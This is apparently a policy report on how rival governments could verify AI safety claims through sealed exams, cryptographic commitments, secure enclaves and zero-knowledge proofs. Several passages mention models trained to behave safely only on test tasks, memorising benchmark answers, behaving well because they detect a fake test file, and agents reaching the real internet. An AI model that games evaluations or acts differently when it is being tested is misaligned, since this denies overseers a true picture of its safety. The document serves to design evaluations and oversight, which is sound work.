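In June 2026 the Singaporean and Korean institutes published a more direct comparison of two governments' results. In *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Baek, Noh and colleagues describe 12 ordinary jobs, such as processing a refund or welcoming a new employee, in which an agent might leak private information without anyone trying to trick it. Both institutes used the same jobs, the same three agent models and the same AI judge, but each built its own software to run the tests. Each institute ran every job ten times with each model, for 360 runs.

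On the six jobs designed in Singapore, one model finished with no errors and no leaks in 58.3% of Singapore's runs but only 35.0% of Korea's. Almost all of this gap came from mistakes in the work itself, which the model made more often on Korea's software. It handled private information properly in all 60 of Singapore's runs and 59 of Korea's 60. In the other five comparisons, which cover the other models and the six Korean jobs, the two institutes' figures were within five percentage points of each other.

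For any one model and set of jobs, the share of runs with no leaks differed by at most 7.5 percentage points between the institutes. This is fairly encouraging for rivals who want to measure a propensity. With a difference that size, they could still distinguish a model that leaks in half its runs from one that almost never does, but they couldn't determine whether a leak rate is above or below 0.1%.

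An agent can also seem safe because it never got far enough to do harm, so the institutes recorded how often this happened. When they tested one model on the Singaporean jobs, 2.1% of the safety questions never arose in Singapore's runs and 12.8% never arose in Korea's. Korea's safety score for that model is therefore based on fewer chances to misbehave. A would need to know this percentage for B-7.

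### What partners took for granted

The institutes shared their test questions, many of which came from public collections. This did no harm because nobody was preparing a model to pass. B would prepare its model to pass, so somebody has to keep the questions secret from B until the test.

They also chose models that belonged to none of the governments involved, and the later reports protected the developers from embarrassment. The report on the second exercise named the two models but did not say which results belonged to which, and the report on the third did not name its models. A claim to have reached an alignment milestone, however, has to name the model, and B's government would treat a failure as a national defeat.

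When Singapore's team measured a maths score that was too low, nobody suspected Singapore of cheating, and the three teams corrected the score by sharing their code with each other. If A had measured a score that was too low for B's model, B would have suspected sabotage. B would also have searched hard only for errors that lowered its score, and A only for errors that raised it. Participants in the 2024 exercise discussed registering their methods in advance, which would limit such disputes.

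Australia's team included outsiders. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025) lists five organisations whose researchers contributed, including a university institute and a security company. Allies can accept such help without much thought, but B would want to vet everyone who saw its model's answers.

Most importantly, nobody gained anything from a pass. The institutes were trying to improve their methods, and Llama's developer was not waiting on a good maths score to resume a paused training run. If a pause depended on the results, each of the disagreements described above would be worth contesting.

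### Four arrangements for rivals

| Arrangement | Who learns what | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Each tests the other's model | Each state sees how its rival's model answers | Each may push the rival's model harder than its own |
| Both watch one test | Both see the questions and the answers | A fault in the shared software misleads both |
| A third country tests | The third country sees everything | Either state may doubt its neutrality or its security |
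| Each tests weights the other has released | Neither gives away anything new | The released model may not be the one that matters |

In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of testing each other's models. Each company ran its own alignment tests, with some of the models' outer safeguards relaxed. Anthropic found some of OpenAI's models more willing than its own to help with simulated misuse, while OpenAI found that Anthropic's models often declined to answer factual questions when they were unsure. Competitors can therefore test each other and publish unwelcome findings. But these two companies work under the same laws, they tested models that any customer could already use, and neither needed the other's approval to continue.

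If states A and B test each other's models, A has a reason to avoid unfair instructions, because B could use them on A's model. A has less reason to avoid them if it has no model awaiting approval, or if B's model is much better and A has more to gain by copying it.

If A and B watch a single test, they can agree on the settings beforehand and inspect any suspicious run together. But with only one set of software, they have no second result to compare. Singapore's mistake in 2024 was discovered because other teams had measured the same model. A and B could instead run the test separately with their own software, exchange results simultaneously and investigate any large difference together. This would cost about twice as much, and both would see the model's answers.

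Singapore would be an obvious third party, since its institute has led or helped to lead all three network exercises. The institute has also piloted tests inside a secure enclave, a protected area of a processor that runs agreed code on data the processor's operator cannot read. China might object that Singapore belongs to a network that China is not part of. Like any neutral monitor, the institute would also attract spies. A panel from several countries would be harder for one state to control, but it would give more people access.

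The last arrangement needs no agreement, because A can download released weights and run them on its own computers. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the renamed US safety institute, has tested models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In September 2025 it reported that they performed worse than American models and were much easier to turn against their users with malicious instructions. The US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented the findings as evidence of American dominance in AI.

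This is useful evidence about those models, and other researchers with the weights can repeat the tests. But Beijing has little reason to accept results that the American government presents as a victory. The arrangement is also lopsided, because Chinese companies have released the weights of many of their strongest models, while the leading American companies mostly keep theirs secret. China could test American models with released weights, such as Llama and Gemma, but it would learn little about the models that the United States most needs to vouch for.

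### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

These arrangements require different amounts of trust. If A and B only exchange methods, A learns how B tests its models but gets no result for any of them. If they test a model together, they get a shared result that either could still ignore. Accepting a result means A lets B resume training because of it. So far the United States and China have talked publicly about exchanging methods, but neither has announced a joint test.

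American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI. In September 2026, the two governments discussed AI as part of their trade talks for the first time, in the United States. China's commerce ministry confirmed this on 24 September, the Chinese business outlet 第一财经 reported in *商务部：在中美经贸磋商机制下 双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* (2026). Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington the same week, at a summit that made "no major breakthroughs", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

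*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' statements about the dialogue. The statements are nearly the same, except that the American one uses the term "super intelligence" and the Chinese one uses "AI". Both governments promise an exchange of views on risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents. The quoted passages do not mention testing.

In a speech in New York on 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States expected China and the United States to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before release at an upcoming meeting, The Straits Times reported. A week later, neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

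Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on AI security risks and keep AI under human control. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) notes that China's official account describes no specific safety mechanism.

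Trump's objection to global rules does not rule out a deal between two countries. *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026) reports that the next day he told reporters that he and Xi had agreed on some "joint guardrails", and that he had earlier said both wanted moderate safety regulations. Bessent said the two leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. In the same interview, he called Chinese models dangerous and said the United States had to stay ahead. Chinese officials who heard this might expect American testers to look for a failure. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, the written statements from the talks do not mention the agreement on military decisions, and neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

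The two governments set their next AI dialogue for 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* on the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. The dialogue is part of the trade talks, so trade disputes could interrupt it. Days before the Shenzhen meeting, Washington tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips and Beijing threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. The current trade truce expires on 10 January 2027 unless the two sides extend it. If either side walked out over chips during a test, the other might suspect it of trying to avoid a bad result.

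### Who would act for each state

Bessent and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, led the September dialogue. They can speak for their governments, but neither runs a laboratory that tests AI models.

On the Chinese side, no single body clearly has both the skills to test a frontier model and the authority to commit the government to the result. The Cyberspace Administration of China oversees pre-launch security assessments and has legal power over Chinese developers, but its assessments deal largely with content, and it is also the country's internet censor. The China AI Safety and Development Association, which started in 2025, presents itself abroad as the counterpart of other countries' safety institutes. It brings together universities and research organisations but has no regulatory power. The Shanghai AI Laboratory has published tests of dangerous capabilities and could probably do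 the technical work, but it also builds models.

Responsibility is divided on the American side too. The Treasury leads the talks, while CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which also administers export controls on chips. China might not want its models tested by the department that decides which chips it may buy.

Each state could name one official with the power to sign a test result and let that official choose the technical staff. The other state should be able to reject a limited number of testers, such as employees of a competing developer. Without a limit, it could delay the test indefinitely by rejecting everyone.

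### A possible first exercise

The United States and China could start with something close to the Singapore-Korea exercise, using one openly released model from each country. Anyone can download these models, so neither state would reveal its best system. Testing for leaks of office data would be safer than testing on cyberattacks or biological weapons, because the test questions would reveal little sensitive information.

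Singapore and Korea made their judging easier by replacing vague questions with factual ones, such as asking whether an email contained a password instead of whether it contained anything sensitive. American and Chinese reviewers could agree on many such questions despite their different laws. The two sides would register their settings first, run the tests separately, and give their results to a third country at the same time so that neither could adjust its figures to match the other's.

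The exercise should also test whether one side can catch the other cheating, which the network's exercises did not set out to measure. Suppose each state secretly puts ten faults into its own software, such as a text limit that cuts off the agent before it can misbehave, and the other state's experts look for them. If they find eight, the best estimate of their detection rate is 80%, but with only ten faults the true rate could plausibly be from about 44% to 97%. In the earlier calculation, A needed a 25% chance of catching a false claim if the penalty was heavy and 67% if it was light. Finding eight faults would therefore be enough with the heavy penalty, but might not be with the light one.

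Real cheating might be harder to find than these faults, because a state that wants to win its rival's trust has little reason to use its best tricks in a practice round. Each state might also hold back its best detection methods so that the other doesn't learn how to evade them.

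## Keeping an agreed test secret from the state being tested

If B may resume training only once its model passes a test, B has a strong incentive to train the model to that test. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) warns that a model could be trained to behave safely only on the test's tasks. Such a model could get a perfect score and be no safer anywhere else. But B is unlikely to sign an agreement that lets A fail it on a test B knows nothing about, so the two states must agree on a test without B learning the questions.

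### What leaked questions do to a score

Leaks distort scores even when nobody intends to cheat. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems that developers have used since August 2024 to measure how well models write software. Each problem comes from a real bug in a public program, and the model passes if its fix satisfies tests it cannot see. OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) that it had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

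OpenAI became suspicious when its own model GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required a setting called "edit_only" that the problem did not clearly ask for. The model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the setting from the program's release notes. OpenAI then used another model, GPT-5, to question one model each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. All three could reproduce the original repair or the exact wording of some problems, and Google's did so for one problem when given only its identification number.

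In the same audit, OpenAI's engineers also examined 138 problems that an earlier model had often failed and found serious faults in 59.4% of them, such as tests that rejected correct repairs. A model that has memorized the original repair can pass such a problem even when a model that works out its own correct repair fails.

Leaked tests raise scores by varying amounts. Cruz and Aji (2026), in *LLM Olympiad*, cite researchers who wrote new school maths problems to match a well-known public set and found that some models' accuracy dropped by up to 13% on the new problems. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) reports a controlled experiment in which small models were trained on data containing up to 3,162 copies of a maths test. Scores rose with the number of copies, and larger models benefited more. If that pattern continues in frontier models,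 which are far larger, a few leaked copies could raise their scores a lot.

A would have trouble detecting afterwards that B had trained on the test. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) points out that a search for exact copies would miss rewritten questions and fragments of solutions, so B could train on those. B could also hide the evidence with more training. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that three detection methods scored between 47% and 57% after such training, on a scale where guessing gives 50%. Another method, which uses a reference for comparison, still scored about 88%, but A would do better to keep the questions from B in the first place.

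### A sealed exam for two states

Cruz and Aji propose a sealed exam for AI models, modelled on the mathematics Olympiad. Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking is Broken*, propose a similar system called PeerBench and have built a prototype. Neither proposal is designed for rival governments, but A and B could adapt them:

1. The states agree on what the test measures, how authors produce the questions and how to score the answers.
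2. Each state writes part of a large pool and publishes a cryptographic commitment to every question, a short value that fixes the question without revealing it.
3. B freezes its model and publishes a commitment to the weights.
4. The states draw questions using a random number that they make together.
5. After the test, the authors reveal the questions used. Both states check them against the commitments and never use them again.

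To test the claim that B-7 rarely attacks computers outside its instructions, the states could agree that every question will give an agent a difficult job in a simulated network. They could define an attack as any login to a machine not on the agent's list, and set the time limit and the tools. B would still not know what the job was or what would tempt the agent to break the rules.

Software can produce many questions of one kind. *MedPhysBench* (2026), a test of medical physics calculations, generates its 1,200 questions from a secret key, and if they leak, a new key produces a new set. This takes little effort, but if B has the generator, it can train on as many similar questions as it likes. That training might make the model safer if the generator covers a broad range of situations, but a narrow generator would teach the model to behave well in only one kind. A should therefore have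 people write some of the scenarios and keep the types of those scenarios secret too, as Cruz and Aji recommend.

B knows the questions its own authors write. If the test contains equal numbers of questions from A and B, and B-7 passes all of B's but only 70% of A's, it scores 85% overall. The states should therefore score B's claim only on questions from A or a third country. B's questions will be useful when A makes a claim.

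### How a commitment works

To commit to a question, A puts the file containing it through a hash function such as SHA-256, a public procedure that turns any file into a number 256 binary digits long. The same file always gives the same number, but changing one comma gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same number. A publishes the number and keeps the file secret. When A later reveals the file, B puts it through the same function and checks that the numbers match.

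A good commitment has two properties, which *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) calls hiding and binding. Hiding means that the published number reveals nothing about the question, and binding means that A cannot later substitute another question. Plain hashing does not fully hide the question, because B could guess a likely question, hash it and look for a match. A prevents this by adding a long random number to each file before hashing it, and reveals the random number along with the question.

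Binding stops A from looking at B's early answers and then switching to harder questions. B must also commit to its weights before it sees any question, because otherwise it could quickly retrain the model after seeing them. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* describes a workflow in which the company sees the audit data before it commits to its model, which would give a dishonest company time to fit the model to the audit.

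If A commits to each question separately, it can reveal 200 questions and keep the rest hidden. *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2019) proposes the same technique for nuclear disarmament in North Korea. The government would commit to a complete list of its nuclear sites at the start and reveal the entries in stages. As inspectors confirmed the revealed entries, they would become more confident about the rest.

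A commitment cannot show that a question is any good, and it does not stop B's spies from stealing the file.

### How the joint draw works

If A chose the questions from the pool, it could pick ones it expected B-7 to fail, while B could pick ones it expected B-7 to pass. The states can prevent this by generating a random number together. Suppose A's pool has 10,000 questions, numbered from 0 to 9,999. A secretly picks 7,313 and B secretly picks 4,902, and each publishes a commitment to its number. Once both commitments are public, the states reveal their numbers and add them. The sum is 12,215, and its last four digits select question 2,215.

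As long as one state picks its number at random and keeps it secret, every question is equally likely, whatever the other state does. Each state therefore only has to trust its own number. *PureLottery* (2024) explains that without the commitments, the last state to announce its number could choose the result. If A announced 7,313 first and B wanted question 500, B could announce 3,187.

To draw 200 questions, the states would pick much longer numbers and feed the combined result into a published program that lists the sample. American election officials choose ballots for audits in a similar way. Colorado rolled twenty ten-sided dice at a public meeting in 2025 to begin the selection, according to the Colorado Department of State's *Colorado Begins Post-Election Audit of 2025 Coordinated Election* (2025). In Orange County, California, members of the public help roll the dice, and observers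 can reproduce the sample themselves, according to the Orange County Registrar of Voters' *Risk Limiting Audit Random Seed*. The *Demonstrative Verification Report* (2025) from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, suggests using a public random number generator to choose which missile silos a state must show to be empty.

The state that reveals its number second can still cheat, because it can work out the draw before revealing and, if it dislikes the result, claim that a computer failure destroyed its number. *Cryptocurrency Smart Contracts for Distributed Consensus of Public Randomness* (2019) calls this hitting the reset button. B would see only the question numbers, so it normally could not tell a good draw from a bad one, but it could if it had stolen part of the pool. If 30% of draws would let B pass, one redraw would raise its chance to 51%. The usual remedies are to require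 a deposit that a state loses if it refuses to reveal its number, or to use a calculation so slow that neither state knows the result until after the deadline for revealing. The agreement could also count a refusal by B as a failed test.

### Why used questions have to go

Once B's computers have processed a question, B may have a copy. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) reports that, for this reason, the organisers of ARC-AGI, a set of reasoning puzzles, tested OpenAI's o3 only on a "semi-private" set and held back their fully secret one. Running the test inside protected hardware can hide the questions from B, but B could still learn about them from its scores. *Turning Lemons into Peaches using Secure Computation* (2018) notes that a seller who runs a secret test too many times can learn about it by comparing products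 with their scores. B could do this by submitting slightly different models, so the agreement should limit how often B may take the test. Wohnig and colleagues suggest that retired questions can still be useful for practice.

Retiring questions after each test uses up the pool quickly. A pool of 10,000 is enough for 50 tests of 200 questions. But to show a failure rate below 0.1%, B needs 3,000 trials without a failure, and the pool is enough for only three tests of that size. A could run each scenario many times to save questions, but those runs would not be independent.

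### Looking for a leak in the scores

Suppose a model passes 70% of the questions it has never seen and every question that has leaked. If 10% of the pool has leaked, its expected score is

0.9 × 70% + 0.1 × 100% = 73%.

For an honest model with a true pass rate of 70%, the standard error on 200 questions, which measures how much the score typically varies by chance, is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 200), or about 3.2 percentage points. The model would therefore usually score between about 64% and 76%, so A could not tell from a score of 73% whether there was a leak.

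A can learn more by comparing the model's scores on old questions, which may have leaked, and newly written ones. If the true pass rates are p₁ on old questions and p₂ on new ones, the number of questions needed in each group is roughly

n = 6.2 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

With a factor of 6.2, A has an 80% chance of detecting the leak if it occurred and a 5% chance of a false alarm if it did not.

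| Share of old questions leaked | Expected score on old questions | Expected score on new questions | Questions needed in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 71.5% | 70% | 11,400 |
| 10% | 73% | 70% | 2,800 |
| 30% | 79% | 70% | 290 |
| 50% | 85% | 70% | 93 |

This method can therefore catch large leaks, but it needs many more questions to catch small ones. It needs far more still when failures are rare, as they should be in an alignment test. If B-7 misbehaves on 1% of new questions and never on leaked ones, a 10% leak lowers its failure rate on old questions only to 0.9%. A would need more than 110,000 questions in each group to detect the difference.

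A model might also do worse on new questions because they are harder. To avoid this, A can write all the questions at once and lock away a random half. If the model later does better on the half that A has used or sent to others, a difference in difficulty is unlikely to be the reason.

Another method, which *Test of Time* (2025) describes as widely used, is to rewrite old questions and see whether the model does worse on the new versions. In the ideal case, the model would do equally well on both versions unless the original had leaked. If 10% of the questions had leaked, it would pass the original but fail the rewrite in 3% of pairs, and about 220 pairs would usually be enough to detect this. But real models can do worse when the wording changes even without a leak, and B could defeat the method by training on its own rewrites.

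If A used only questions written after B had frozen its model, an earlier leak could not affect the score. But Wohnig and colleagues warn that question writers who already know a model can choose questions to make it fail. A should therefore commit to its pool of questions before B announces its claim, so that the publication dates show A did not write them in response.

### Failing a test nobody let you see

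Even with these protections, B might fail because A wrote bad questions. After abandoning SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro, but later estimated that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks were broken. A could also choose questions that put B at a disadvantage. Wohnig and colleagues describe how the organisers of Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard public test, kept only questions that five chosen models had failed, which made those five look worse than models that came later. They also point out that AI tests, unlike important exams for people, have no appeals process.

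The agreement could give B some protection in four ways.

| Protection | What B gets | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Sample questions | A chance to object before the test | B can train on the style |
| Later disclosure | The exact questions its model failed | It comes after the verdict |
| Appeals | A way to overturn the verdict | B will challenge only the questions it failed |
| Neutral custodian | An outside check of the whole pool | Both states must trust the custodian |

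Sample questions are most useful if the states draw them from the sealed pool by the same joint method. If A chose the samples, it could show B its best work. If B examines 100 randomly drawn questions and finds no faults, then by the rule of three it can be 95% confident that less than about 3% of the pool has faults B would recognise. If 30% of the pool were broken, as in SWE-Bench Pro, B would expect to find about 30 bad questions. A would have to retire only the 100 questions B examined.

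Later disclosure lets B check whether A's questions followed the agreed rules. It also lets other laboratories rerun the test, which partly meets Dong's call for replicable testing. But disclosure helps B little unless B can do something about a bad question.

Appeals would give B that power, but the appeal panel has to review passes as well as failures. Suppose the pass mark is 75% and B-7 passes 140 of 200 questions, or 70%. If the panel removes 20 faulty questions that B-7 failed, its score rises to 140 out of 180, or 78%, and it passes the test. But if B-7 also passed 30 faulty questions, removing those too lowers its score to 110 out of 150, or 73%, and it fails. The panel would also have to settle arguments about behaviour, such as whether the automated reply in AISI's test gave Astra permission to attack.

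A neutral custodian could examine every question before the test. *TRUCE* (2024) notes that the owner of a test could show an auditor good questions and then use bad ones, and suggests a commitment to prevent this. Finding a neutral custodian is harder. Wohnig and colleagues suggest NIST (the US standards agency), MLCommons (an industry group), or a board from several institutions with rotating members. China might object to NIST because it belongs to the same department as CAISI.

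For most questions, random samples, later disclosure and appeals should be enough. The custodian is most useful when B must never see the questions.

### Questions that are dangerous in themselves

A cannot safely publish questions about biological weapons after the test or give B a random sample of them. The same is true of cyberattack questions that contain an unfixed software flaw.

Cruz and Aji suggest delaying the release of security-sensitive tasks or removing the dangerous parts. A delay suits many cyber questions, because a flaw is much less dangerous once the software's users have installed a patch. A biological method does not become less dangerous in this way, so A might have to keep a question about one secret indefinitely.

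*Hashmarks* (2023) proposes publishing dangerous questions while hiding the answers. Experts write questions, hash the correct answers and try to answer one another's questions as a check. An auditor then publishes the questions with the hashed answers. Anyone can test a model by hashing its answer and comparing the result with the published hash. The method needs short, exact answers that are hard to guess. It could measure what B-7 knows about a pathogen, but it would not show whether B-7 would misuse that knowledge against its instructions.

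An alignment test can often work without real dangerous material. A could give B-7 a locked file labelled as a weapons protocol, fill it with nonsense and see whether the model breaks into it. But a capable model might detect that the file is fake and behave well for that reason.

If A needs real material, it can use protected hardware to hide the prompts from B. In *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) consider this particularly important for cybersecurity and government tests. If B appeals, a few experts whom both states have approved could read the disputed question under the custodian's supervision. They could check it against the commitment A published before the test, to make sure A was not showing them a fairer question than the one B-7 failed.

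## Testing a model without handing over its weights

A sealed exam fails if B can read the questions while its model is answering them, but B will not load its weights onto a computer that A controls. Bucknall and colleagues argue that outside testing of proprietary models has to protect both sides' secrets. In a double-blind evaluation, B loads its weights and A loads its questions onto a computer that neither side can inspect and that releases only the result they agreed to share.

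### How a secure enclave works

The protected part of that computer's processor is called a secure enclave. As *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains, the manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip uses them to derive a private key for signing messages. The manufacturer also publishes certificates that let anyone check that a signature came from a genuine chip.

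Each time an enclave starts, the chip makes a temporary key and encrypts everything the enclave keeps in memory, so someone who reads the memory directly sees only scrambled data. The chip destroys the key when the enclave stops. According to Anthropic, an enclave also disables debugging tools, which would otherwise let the operator watch or alter a program while it runs.

A and B also need to know which program the enclave is running. They find out through attestation, a record of the running code signed by the hardware. As the machine starts, each layer of software hashes the next before handing over control, up to the test program. The chip signs the list of hashes, and each state compares it with the list it expects. A also sends a fresh random number that the signed record must include, so B cannot reuse an old one.

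A hash is informative only if the states know which software produces it. The software should therefore be public, and compiling it should always give exactly the same file, so that A's engineers can compile it themselves and check that they get the same hash.

The states still have to trust the chip's manufacturer. The chip's innermost code is secret, so only the manufacturer can vouch for it. The manufacturer could also help the company that runs the machine get around the protection.

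### A test from start to finish

Adapted to A and B, the procedure has eight steps.

1. **Mock assets.** B supplies a fake model that takes the same kind of input as B-7 but contains none of its weights. A supplies a few fake questions.
2. **Submitted code.** A writes its test program using the fake model and submits it. B submits the code that runs B-7.
3. **Approval.** Each state reads the other's code and the rules on who gets the results. The enclave runs nothing until both approve.
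4. **Attestation.** Both states check the signed list of hashes.
5. **Encrypted transfer.** B sends the weights and A sends the questions, through encrypted channels that end inside the enclave.
6. **Execution.** B-7 answers the questions.
7. **Release.** The enclave sends the agreed results to the agreed recipients.
8. **Erasure.** The enclave deletes what remains and shuts down.

Approval is difficult because the code may be secret. B's code, for example, reveals how B designed its model. But A cannot approve code it has not read, since a hidden line might copy the questions to B. Trask, Messing and colleagues propose letting each side black out parts of its code and having software check that the hidden parts use only operations from an approved list. The list would include adding two tables of numbers but not opening a network connection.

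Whoever hosts the enclave can switch it off, so B could interrupt a test it expected to fail. The states should therefore record every start and count an unexplained interruption against the host.

### What the two pilots showed

OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, tried the procedure in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK institute. The trial used GPT-2, an old and openly released model, and five rows of a public biology dataset. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that agreeing on the test and running it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on the same call. Moving the files, running the model and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that.

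Neither side put any secrets at risk, and the researcher who ran the test could see the model's whole design. The trial showed that two organisations could complete the steps together, and that most of the work was reaching agreement. Rivals would take far longer than 28 minutes, because each would search the other's code for traps.

A second pilot, announced in August 2026, used weights and prompts that were actually secret. AVERI, an American institute that promotes independent AI audits, tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with unreleased prompts from the industry group MLCommons. The prompts covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm, and no model had ever processed them. Singapore's institute then tested the same model with its own prompts about harmful content in Singapore. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary,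 frontier-class AI model*, the testers could not see the weights, and Google could not see the prompts or the responses.

The joint technical report by Trask, Messing and colleagues gives no scores, so the pilot is evidence about the method and not about Gemini's safety. It also lists several ways in which the testers still had to trust Google:

- Google could not run the model with open-source code alone, so AVERI could not inspect all the code or confirm that it used only approved operations. AVERI knew this and accepted it.
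- Outsiders could not reproduce the exact operating-system files, because building them requires private signing keys.
- Google's own services signed and checked the attestation.

Google also owned the cloud on which the test ran. The enclave was therefore supposed to keep out the company being tested, yet that company helped to vouch for the enclave. Friendly evaluators may accept this arrangement from a company, but A could not accept it from B.

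The pilot was also small. Flash-Lite ran on a single graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that does most AI computing, whereas the largest models need many GPUs working together. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues warn that in a large cluster, the timing of messages between GPUs might leak information about the model.

AVERI's staff read and judged the model's answers themselves. If A's staff did that, A could use the answers to help copy B-7. An AI judge inside the enclave could instead grade the answers and release only a score, but the AI judges in the institutes' joint exercises made too many mistakes to measure a rare failure.

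To test whether B-7 attacks other computers, the states would also have to put a simulated network inside the enclave for the agent to act on. This would take more work than sending a list of prompts, but the ban on outside connections would make it harder for the agent to reach the real internet, which agents at OpenAI and Anthropic did.

### Proving a score with mathematics

B could give A a zero-knowledge proof instead of relying on trusted hardware. The proof would convince A that the weights B had committed to produced a certain score on a certain test, while revealing nothing else about the weights.

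Such a proof is possible because checking a calculation can take much less work than repeating it. Running a model consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers. Suppose B says that multiplying tables X and Y gives table Z, and each table has 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns. Repeating the multiplication would take A about 10¹² steps. A can instead choose a random list of 10,000 numbers, r, and check whether

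X × (Y × r) = Z × r.

This check takes about 3 × 10⁸ steps, over 3,000 times fewer. If the states do the arithmetic modulo a prime p, keeping only remainders after division by p, a wrong Z passes with probability at most 1/p, which is about one in two billion for a prime near two billion.

In this simple check, A sees the tables. In a zero-knowledge proof, B commits to the tables and to random numbers that disguise everything it reveals. A can check that the disguised numbers satisfy the right equations without learning the originals.

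In *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) used proofs of this kind to show that models with private weights had achieved stated scores on public test data. Doing this for language models is much harder because they need many more calculations. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that an earlier system, zkLLM, takes 388 seconds to prove one run of a model with 7 billion weights. The paper's own method is far faster, but it reveals some of the weights to the person checking.

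In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) proves a 4,096-token run of Qwen2.5-32B, which has 32 billion weights, in 92.5 seconds on one GPU, at a cost of 6.4 cents. At that price, proving the answers to 3,000 questions would cost $192. But proving a run takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model. If the same ratio applied to AISI's network tests, which cost $168 each, proving 3,000 of them would cost very roughly $21 million to $25 million. A state could afford this for an important decision, but not for routine tests.

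Sable does not hide the weights. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs of this kind would leak a closed model's weights. A test of 3,000 questions, with one proof per question, stays under that number. But 3,000 agent runs of 200 steps each, with one proof per step, would need 600,000 proofs, 30 times the estimated number that would leak B-7's weights.

FlashProve, a system from Anthropic, hides the weights. Solberg reports that it works on Llama 4 Maverick, which has about 400 billion weights but uses only about 16 billion for each token. By default, each proof covers a passage of 1,024 tokens and checks only the next token. At the reported speed, each proof takes about nine seconds of computing. The system can serve at most 688,127 batches of proofs before B must commit to the weights again.

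*FlashProve-Next* (2026) describes a design whose secrecy does not depend on the number of proofs. It needs about 32 to 64 bytes of storage per weight, so a model with a trillion weights would need 32 to 64 terabytes, which is not a serious obstacle for a state.

A proof can keep B's secrets from A, but B has to run the model to make the proof, so it sees A's questions. This is the larger problem for a secret test.

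B also has to convert the model to exact whole-number arithmetic, because ordinary AI software rounds numbers in ways that vary from one run to the next. Solberg found that the converted Qwen2.5-32B had the same most likely next token as the original in 86.3% of cases. A would therefore be testing a slightly different model, and in a long agent run, one different token can change everything that follows. The proof covers only the model's calculations, so if B controls the simulated network, it could feed B-7 false responses and still produce a valid proof of how the model reacted.

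The states could use a proof to check an enclave. A reveals the questions after the test anyway, so B can see them by then. A could then choose 50 of the 3,000 answers at random and ask B to prove that the committed weights produced them. If the enclave had faked 10% of the answers, A would have a 99.5% chance of including at least one fake. But B may need to hide only three failures to pass, and the sample would have about a 5% chance of including any of those altered answers. For this check, B would have to use the same converted model in the enclave as in the proof.

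### Looking inside the model

All the tests described so far treat the model as a black box. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) stresses that evaluators need to understand a model's internals to uncover hidden risks. With grey-box access, A could study activations, the intermediate numbers that a model calculates while it works. From these, A might discover that the model was hiding an ability, even if its answers did not reveal it.

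But activations can also reveal the weights. Many parts of a model multiply a list of d numbers by a table of weights. If A can see what goes into such a part and what comes out, it can calculate every weight in the table from d suitable examples. If d is 10,000, one prompt of 10,000 tokens could supply all the examples. Grey-box access is therefore safe for B only if the enclave limits which numbers A can take out. For example, A could train a lie detector on the activations inside the enclave and take out only its accuracy.

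*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes an enclave with a standard set of measuring tools and a controlled way to release their results. It describes the enclave hardware as ready for production, but the measuring tools still need to be built and tested.

An early trial suggests that speed won't be the main obstacle. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) describes how the Brussels think tank Pour Demain used eight American GPUs to study activations in GLM-5.1, a Chinese model with about 744 billion weights. The enclave slowed this work by about 33%, while it slowed running the model normally by about 7%. McCann-Sayles and Verma work for Tinfoil, which supplied the enclave service.

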